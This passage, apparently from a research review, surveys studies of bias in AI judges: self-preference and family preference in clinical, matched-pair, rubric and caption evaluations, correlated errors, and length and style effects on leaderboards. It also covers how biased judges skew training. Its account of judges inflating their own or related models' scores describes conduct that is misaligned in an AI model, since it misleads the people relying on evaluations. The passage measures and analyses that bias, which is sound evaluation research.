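Another option is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured how often a judge picked its own answer in such pairs and subtracted a baseline:

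bias = share of matched pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share expected without self-preference

The result depends on how the evaluator decides that two answers are equally good.

### Two early explanations

Zheng and colleagues raised the problem of judges favouring their own answers in 2023. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. They found that the better a model recognized its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues object that the models in such comparisons may have picked their own text because it was better.

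Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity instead. They found that judges rated text with low perplexity more highly than people did. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the text's n word pieces. If every probability is 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.1, it is 10. A model mostly writes word pieces to which it gives high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity.

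If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, they should favour only text that they identify as their own. If the cause is familiarity, they should also favour text that resembles their own, such as the answers of a closely related model.

### Eight judges on clinical questions

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released their study as a preprint in September 2026. They had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted through the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from first to eighth.

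All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table's two columns of average places are calculated from the published win rates and overall ranks. The difference is the published figure, which also corrects for the order of the answers.

| Judge | Its answers' place, other judges | Its answers' place, own verdict | Difference | Own-win rate |
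|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 chose its own answers over a rival's more often than any other judge did, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. The Qwen models rarely chose their own answers, which would make them look unbiased by that measure, yet they still ranked those answers higher than the other judges did.

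The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could move its own answers up by only about one place, and it almost always did. The difference of 0.97 places may therefore understate its preference for its own answers.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Differences in raw scores between judges reflect both strictness and self-preference.

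When the researchers removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the average difference was 1.26 places. On 200 questions, telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the difference from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding names therefore does not prevent judges from favouring their own answers.

The eight models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model as the patient. The judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. The average difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for the written answers, and it did not clearly change with length. Qwen3.5 122B's consultations ranked first of eight after two turns and last after eight, and its own-win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. But it placed its own consultations higher than the other judges did at every length.

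Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues released the preprint, so it remains possible that GPT-5.6 Sol recognized merits in its answers that the other judges missed. Each model also answered each question only once.

### Twenty judges on matched pairs

Yang and colleagues found more mixed results in April 2026. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They treated two answers as equally good if their averages differed by at most 0.25.

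Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with matched answers from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the model compared matched pairs written by other models, and the researchers counted how often it picked a target answer they had designated in advance.

The table also shows how often each judge picked the better answer in 100 pairs where the reference scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

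| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target (baseline) | Bias (points) | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three scored close to zero. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three, but only because it almost never picked the same answer in both orders of presentation. It did no better than guessing on the clear pairs.

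Seven of the 20 judges were right on fewer than 80% of the clear pairs, and Yang and colleagues consider those judges' bias scores meaningless. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were in between. LongCat was the most accurate judge on the clear pairs and had the strongest bias. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either, so an evaluator can't avoid self-preference by choosing the most capable judge.

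"Equal quality" here means equal according to the scores of two other AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that the researchers allowed within a pair. To check the scores, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups agreed with the scores on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of cases, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance.

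Subtracting the baseline also does less to remove a judge's general preferences for a certain style or length than Yang and colleagues claim. They designated the targets without regard to style, so the baseline should be roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. If a judge likes bullet points and also writes more of them than other models, it will pick its own answers more often than the baseline. The method will then report self-preference, even if the judge likes other models' bullet points just as much.

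### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies define an unbiased judge differently. Yang and colleagues expect it to pick its own answer in about half of the matched pairs where it makes a consistent choice. Ansari and colleagues expect it to treat its own answers as other judges do. If Claude picks its own answers in 30% of a set of matched pairs and other judges pick them in 20%, Claude disfavours itself by the first standard, because 30% is below half, but favours itself by 10 percentage points by the second.

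The reference judges may also have caused part of the difference. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, the matched answers from other models will be better than Claude's. Claude would then be right to prefer them, but Yang and colleagues' method would record Claude's preference as a bias against its own answers. Ansari and colleagues used seven reference judges, so their result depends less on any one judge, but those judges may also share preferences.

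The tasks also differed. Many models give nearly the same advice about cleaning a showerhead, while clinical answers can differ in their sources, caution and completeness. The matched-pair judges replied with a single letter, while the clinical judges scored and ranked eight answers at once, so a judge could move its own answer up several places. The clinical study tested newer and mostly stronger models. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own verdicts. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure alone.

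### Yes-or-no criteria

On some tasks a program can decide whether an answer is right, so the evaluator doesn't need other judges as a reference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses two such benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the study used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests of whether the code works. Twelve models answered the questions, then judged whether each answer met each criterion.

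The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios for five of the judges, including those on code for other models from the same family. HealthBench, the medical benchmark, has no program to check the answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges instead.

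| Judge | Own answers, IFEval | Own answers, code | Relatives' answers, code | Own answers, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but for most of them the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio, for example, was 1.47, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53. On code, most judges clearly favoured their own answers.

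GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that had data, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's apparent self-preference.

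Even GPT-5's high ratio may not reflect a preference for its own code. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when grading, and would then pass the resulting mistake whether it appeared in its own program or another model's.

Pombal and colleagues also tested the two early explanations, recognition and familiarity, on nine open-weight judges. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it did not identify. This supports recognition, but a judge may also claim an answer as its own because it thinks the answer is good. Familiarity did not explain the whole effect, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the answers with the lowest perplexity.

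After adjusting for general leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100 on HealthBench, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. The Llama judges showed no such preference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers much more in pairwise comparisons than when they checked one criterion at a time.

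### Telling a judge which answer is its own

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having models select story elements instead of writing text. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence elements, such as events and characters, and had each model select 20 for a story, 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

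Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluding two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores.

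That average may combine preferences in opposite directions. Before the adjustment, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B scored their own selections 0.67 and 0.90 points lower than those of others. The effect differed considerably between judges when the researchers let it vary. Their result therefore shows no general tendency towards self-preference on this task, but individual judges may still be biased.

The researchers then tested whether labels affected the scores. For each judge, they paired selections that it had scored almost equally, one of its own and one by another model. The judge scored each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the first label, regardless of which model had made the selection.

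Six judges gave selections higher scores when these were labelled as the judge's own than when they had no label, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less under its own.

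The effect also appeared with real text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

This seems to conflict with the clinical study, in which revealing the authors slightly weakened self-preference. But Ansari and colleagues gave the names of the models, and a model may not know its own product name. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three judges tested. The words "your own selection" state directly that the work is the judge's. Such direct wording matters when a developer has a model write, grade and revise a draft, since the prompts may well identify the draft as the model's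 own.

### Favouring related models

A judge may also favour models from its own family. In the clinical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show how much a judge favours the other model in its family.

But the two published averages allow a rough estimate. Let s be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer compared with judges from other families, and r the number by which it raises its relative's. The family figure is the average of the two, so

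(s + r) / 2 = 1.27

The earlier figure of 1.22 compares a judge with seven others, one of which is its relative. The relative also raises the answer, which improves the average of the seven by r / 7 places, so

s − r / 7 = 1.22

These equations give an s of about 1.4 and an r of about 1.2. If the two averages cover the same verdicts, the judges favoured a related model's answers nearly as much as their own. This fits familiarity or shared preferences better than the judges recognising their own text, although a judge could mistake a related model's answer for its own.

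The results for code were similar. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than towards its own (5.97). By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on a related model than on unrelated ones when it judged medical answers.

Koyama and colleagues found that AI judges of image captions favoured their own. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored their own and one another's captions, giving about 1.3 million scores. The researchers put each judge's average scores on a common scale to remove differences in leniency, then did the same with the scores each model received to remove differences in caption quality. After these adjustments, all twelve judges gave their own captions a higher score than the average judge did. They also report mutual preferences within some model families, which they think may come from shared components and training data.

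The self-preference score shows how unusual a judge's verdict is, but not how large the bias is. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, 3.02, and the maximum possible with twelve judges is about 3.2. If eleven judges gave a model's captions 0.70 and the model gave its own captions 0.71, its score would be at the maximum, even though a difference of 0.01 would hardly affect a comparison.

### Judges that share a system's mistakes

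A judge can overrate another model's answers if both make the same mistakes, even if the judge doesn't favour the other model's style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

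The researchers then made one model the judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others, as Dorner and colleagues did on MMLU. A system therefore earns points when it makes the same mistake as the judge, but the two can also choose different wrong answers because each question has four options.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks two systems, one weaker than itself and one stronger. Suppose also that when a system and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

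| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right where the judge is also right | 55 | 78 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong together with the judge | 15 | 8 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 9 | 4.8 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 82.8 |

The judge scores the weaker system 4 points too high and the stronger one about 7 points too low, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to about 19. If the weaker system is related to the judge and shares 90% of the judge's wrong answers, its score rises to 68.5. If it shares only a third of them, as expected by chance, it gets the correct score of 60.

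In the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Here, too, a judge can appear to favour models from its own company without recognizing or preferring their text.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but does not remove it. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even across companies, which also limits how well judges on a panel can correct each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. To find a judge that does not share a system's mistakes, an evaluator has to compare the two models' answers on questions with known solutions.

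## What judge bias does to published rankings and to training

Researchers can measure how judge bias affects a published ranking by recalculating it without the estimated effect of a feature such as length, or by having a different judge evaluate the same answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2 is a leaderboard with 805 prompts. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues tested how much length affected the score by comparing the reference model with its own usual answers. With no change in its instructions, it would score 50%. Its win rate fell to about 23% when they told it to be as concise as possible, and rose to about 64% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The model was the same each time, though part of the difference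 may be deserved because short answers may leave out something useful.

Dubois and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of length and remove it. In simplified form, the regression predicts each verdict from

log-odds that the model beats the reference = a + d + b × L

Here a is the model's advantage over the reference, d adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and L is the difference in length between the two answers. After fitting the regression to the verdicts, the evaluator sets L to zero and averages the predicted win rates over all prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference's.

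Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons when its answer is longer than the reference's and 50% when its answer is shorter by the same amount. If its answer is longer on 80% of the prompts, its raw win rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66%. The log-odds of the two win rates are 0.85 and 0, and their midpoint, 0.42, corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of about 60%.

With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the reference model scored about 42% and 52%, a much narrower range than before. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If the judge and the voters had favoured length equally, removing its effect from only one ranking should have made the two less alike, so the increase suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

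Length control still changes results for newer models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* controlled for length in several AlpacaEval results in two ways, by keeping only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the reference's length and by using a regression for each model. By raw win rate, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter on average. After length control, the order depended on the judge and the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Opus higher on prompts with answers of similar length.

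In another unexpected result, Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B with every judge, both by raw win rate and by the two adjusted win rates. It wrote longer answers, so the raw result alone could have been an effect of length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's correction for style removes an effect of style on human voters. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, recalculated the ranking in August 2024 while controlling for the length of the answers and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists in them.

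According to the copy of the announcement on Arena, as the site is now called, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. In 2025, Arena extended the method to cover the number of emojis and sentiment, which is rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

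These adjustments show how much a ranking depends on style, but not whether voters were wrong to care about it. Xu and colleagues proved for AI judges that comparisons alone cannot show whether a judge favors length itself or long answers tend to be better. If headings helped voters find what they needed, the adjusted ranking underrates systems that used them well.

The effect of style also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes differently for search answers than for ordinary chat. A style adjustment estimated on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

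In May 2026, Arena corrected for two further biases in votes from a new source. Since March, it had turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry model on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Rankings based on people's votes can therefore also have position bias and something like family preference, although a model from the same organization might also continue a conversation more smoothly.

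AI judges now also contribute to some of Arena's own rankings. In October 2026, the site began using one to decide whether an AI agent's command had failed, replacing simple rules that sometimes misjudged failures. It changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models moved up or down. Readers therefore can't tell from the new ranking how much of the movement came from the judge.

### Five judges on the same 4,000 votes

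Changing the judge shows how much a ranking depends on the judge. Han and Kim gave five judges the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs of systems. Each comparison had a vote from one visitor. The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order.

Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the main verdicts, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They expected the judges to disagree with voters on many individual comparisons but still rank the systems similarly, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The median was only 0.67.

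The table shows each judge's agreement with the voters, then how many points its scores for each company's systems were above or below the voters' scores. A win counts as 100 points and a tie as 50.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
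| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

With nine systems, a tau of 0.89 means the judge and the voters ordered 2 of the 36 pairs differently. A tau of 0.67 means 6 pairs, and 0.17 means 15.

The kappas are low, with a median of 0.22, partly because Han and Kim kept only the votes that named a winner but counted a judge's tie as a disagreement. If the votes were split evenly between left and right, the published figures imply that the judges agreed with the voter on between 54% (GPT-6 Luna) and 70% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the comparisons in which they named a winner. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters on 87% of such comparisons. The newer study's comparisons may be harder because its systems are closer in quality, but the two studies also used different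 judges and prompts.

### Separating bias from noise in the judge swap

A judge that makes only random errors can also produce a different ranking, especially with only nine systems. Han and Kim simulated judges that kept each real judge's tie rate and agreement rate but placed their disagreements at random. For all five judges, the real tau was within the range containing 95% of the simulated values. The rankings alone therefore cannot show that any judge was biased.

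The scores by company are stronger evidence, because random errors would not consistently favour one company. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each favoured their own developer's systems more than voters did, while Haiku disfavoured its own developer's systems. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no clear preference for OpenAI but strongly favoured Anthropic.

Some of these differences may arise only because a judge is more consistent than individual voters. The voters' top four systems all came from Google and OpenAI, and their bottom three all came from Anthropic. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a Google system to an Anthropic one. A judge that always picks the majority's choice would score the Google system 40 points higher than the voters did, even with no preference for Google. Haiku and Flash-Lite both scored Google's and OpenAI's systems higher than the voters did, and Anthropic's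 lower. Greater consistency could explain how they differed from the voters by 10 points or more and still reproduced the voters' ranking almost exactly.

Greater consistency cannot explain the Anthropic results for Opus, Sonnet and Luna, because these judges raised systems that voters had placed near the bottom. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The judges may still have been right, because Arena votes record preferences and a stronger judge may give more weight to correctness than casual visitors do. Han and Kim suggest this as a possible reason why Opus and Sonnet agreed less with voters than Haiku did, but they did not test it.

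More data also helps distinguish noise from bias, since extra verdicts reduce only noise. Han and Kim repeatedly drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts from each of 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear preference. They measured how large a sample a judge needed to favour the same system as the voters at least 95% of the time.

| Source of the verdicts | Pairs settled with 25 | Pairs needing 50 or 100 | Pairs not settled |
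|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than the voters on several pairs. On most of the pairs that the other judges did not settle, the judge either favoured the system that the voters did not, or its verdicts were split too close to 50% to settle the pair. More verdicts would not help in the first case and might not in the second.

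A second judge did not guarantee a correct result either. Luna found a statistically clear winner in 14 of the 23 pairs, but only seven of those winners matched the voters' choice. Requiring Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree with Luna raised the share to seven of eight, but left the other 15 pairs undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so comparing them with each other did not reveal the error.

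The study has other limits. Luna ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly, which may explain some of Luna's poor result. Han and Kim also departed from their plan by dropping a sixth judge after seeing the results of the three Anthropic models. They disclosed the change and say the reason was logistical.

### Twelve judges and a single voter

Arena published its own analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, in September 2026. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from that year. Most favoured their own answers and those of related models. According to Arena's summary, judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This figure is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time.

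The judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Because each comparison had only one vote, this does not establish that unanimous judges are wrong about 40% of the time.

The result depends on how often people agree with each other. Suppose that 60.6% of people would choose the same answer as the judges on every comparison. The judges would then always be choosing the majority's answer, and the disagreements would all come from ordinary differences in taste. Now suppose that 89% of people agree on the better answer in each comparison, which means that two random people agree about 80% of the time. If the judges choose the majority answer on a share f of the comparisons, then

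0.89f + 0.11(1 − f) = 0.606

This gives an f of 0.64, so the judges would unanimously disagree with most people on more than a third of the comparisons. Arena could tell these cases apart by collecting several votes on each comparison.

Han and Kim found a similar pattern. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where each named a winner, compared with 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. They say their data cannot separate a shared bias from noise in the votes. Once many votes were averaged, the three judges shared a wrong conclusion about only one of the 23 pairs of systems, which is consistent with noise playing a substantial part. But averaging would also hide a shared bias that affects all the systems about equally.

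### Re-runs, prompts and a change of judge

*Pinned and Still Unstable* separates three reasons a leaderboard might change: the judge gives different verdicts when rerun, the evaluators happen to choose different prompts, or they use a different judge. Four judges each evaluated ten models ten times, using the same stored answers and the judges' least random setting every time. All the judges ran on one cloud platform.

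As a judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on about 5% of the items when re-run. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 0.13%. Most of these changes cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, but two nearly equal models in the middle of the ranking, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, swapped places.

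The choice of prompts made a larger difference. The study resampled the prompts many times and checked whether each model stayed ahead of the one ranked just below it. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard did not keep their order reliably enough to count as distinguishable. The number was still six after the study averaged out the judge's variation between runs, so even a perfectly consistent judge would leave those pairs unresolved. The result applies to these ten models, and a leaderboard with larger gaps between models would have fewer unresolved pairs.

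Changing the judge caused the largest differences, although all the judges saw the same prompts and answers.

| Two rankings compared | Kendall's tau, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Same judge, run twice (average for each of four judges) | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 |

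A tau of 0.42 means that two judges put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. The judges agreed much more on AlpacaEval, with taus from 0.87 to 0.96. A length limit cut some Arena-Hard answers short, and judges may differ in how they treat these. The figures show that the judges have different preferences, but without human votes on the same items, they don't show which of them is biased.

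The study also examined 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Nine came from the way developers position their models, four from public leaderboards and two from the researcher's own expectations. Twelve of them held in every run with Gemini as judge. Only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. The seven failures had different causes:

- In three cases, the judges disagreed about the winner.
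- In two, the usual winner was the expected one, but a judge sometimes reversed the result when it ran again.
- In two, every judge consistently preferred the other model. One of these was the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, where length control changed the outcome.

The test is strict because a single reversed run counts as a failure. Ten results would survive if each had to hold only in most runs of each judge. The last two failures may also mean that the expectation was wrong. One disagreement resembles self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. The unfinished answers could also explain this.

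Judges also differ in how strictly they score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same MT-bench answers an average score of 9.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. A reader comparing scores from two reports therefore has to know whether both used the same judge.

### Good verdicts and good rankings

In *JuStRank* (2025), Gera and colleagues compared the system rankings produced by 48 judge set-ups with a human-based leaderboard. Set-ups that did well on individual verdicts did not always rank systems well.

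Han and Kim's results fit this only in part. The five judges ranked in nearly the same order by kappa as by tau, so choosing the judge with the highest kappa would also have produced one of the best rankings. But the size of a judge's kappa was a poor guide to how well it ranked systems. Haiku's kappa of 0.27 would look like a failure by most standards, yet Haiku reordered only two pairs of systems.

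Even very accurate judges can give systems noticeably different scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models marked 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but switching to another model changed leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points.

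Two equally accurate judges can give the same system different scores. Suppose each makes 21 errors on 600 answers, an accuracy of 96.5%. If one accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, it counts 11 too many as correct. If the other accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 17 right ones, it counts 13 too few. The system's two scores then differ by 24 answers, or 4 percentage points. Comparing two models with the same judge would be safer, as long as the judge is equally lenient to both.

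The 96.5% may be slightly too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it, and they settled only 47 of the 600 answers by hand, so an error shared by that many set-ups would count as a correct verdict.

### When a judge supplies the training signal

Judge bias changes the scores of existing answers on a leaderboard, and when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, it also changes the answers that the model will write.

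Suppose a developer has a model write eight answers to each question and trains it to imitate the one that the judge scores highest. Among the eight, quality and length vary independently. Measured in standard deviations, the judge's score is

score = quality + 0.5 × length

The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. An unbiased judge would therefore pick answers that average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in quality and are of ordinary length. The biased judge picks answers that average only 1.27 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and 0.64 above it in length. If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, the chosen answers are on average 64 words longer than usual.

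The developer may not notice, because quality still improves nearly as much as it would with an unbiased judge. If the developer also measures progress with the same judge, the chosen answers score 1.59 above average (1.27 + 0.5 × 0.64), which overstates the real improvement by a quarter.

The problem grows when quality becomes harder to improve. If the quality of the eight answers varies only half as much, while their length varies as before, the judge picks answers that are 0.5 above average in quality and a full standard deviation longer. Half of the measured gain then comes from length. A model trained on these choices over several rounds could keep getting wordier while its quality improves more slowly.

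Training with a biased judge can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the judge. In *One Bias After Another*, the DeBERTa reward model did much better on verbose solutions, so training with it would probably make answers longer. The other four reward models did better on concise solutions. If that is because they favor brevity, training with them would make answers shorter, perhaps by leaving out steps that a reader needs.

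Style could change in the same way. When Arena introduced its sentiment adjustment in 2025, it noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Training on human or AI preferences may have contributed, but developers could also have chosen a warmer tone. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one on the judge's ordinary verdicts and one on verdicts adjusted for style, and compare their answers.

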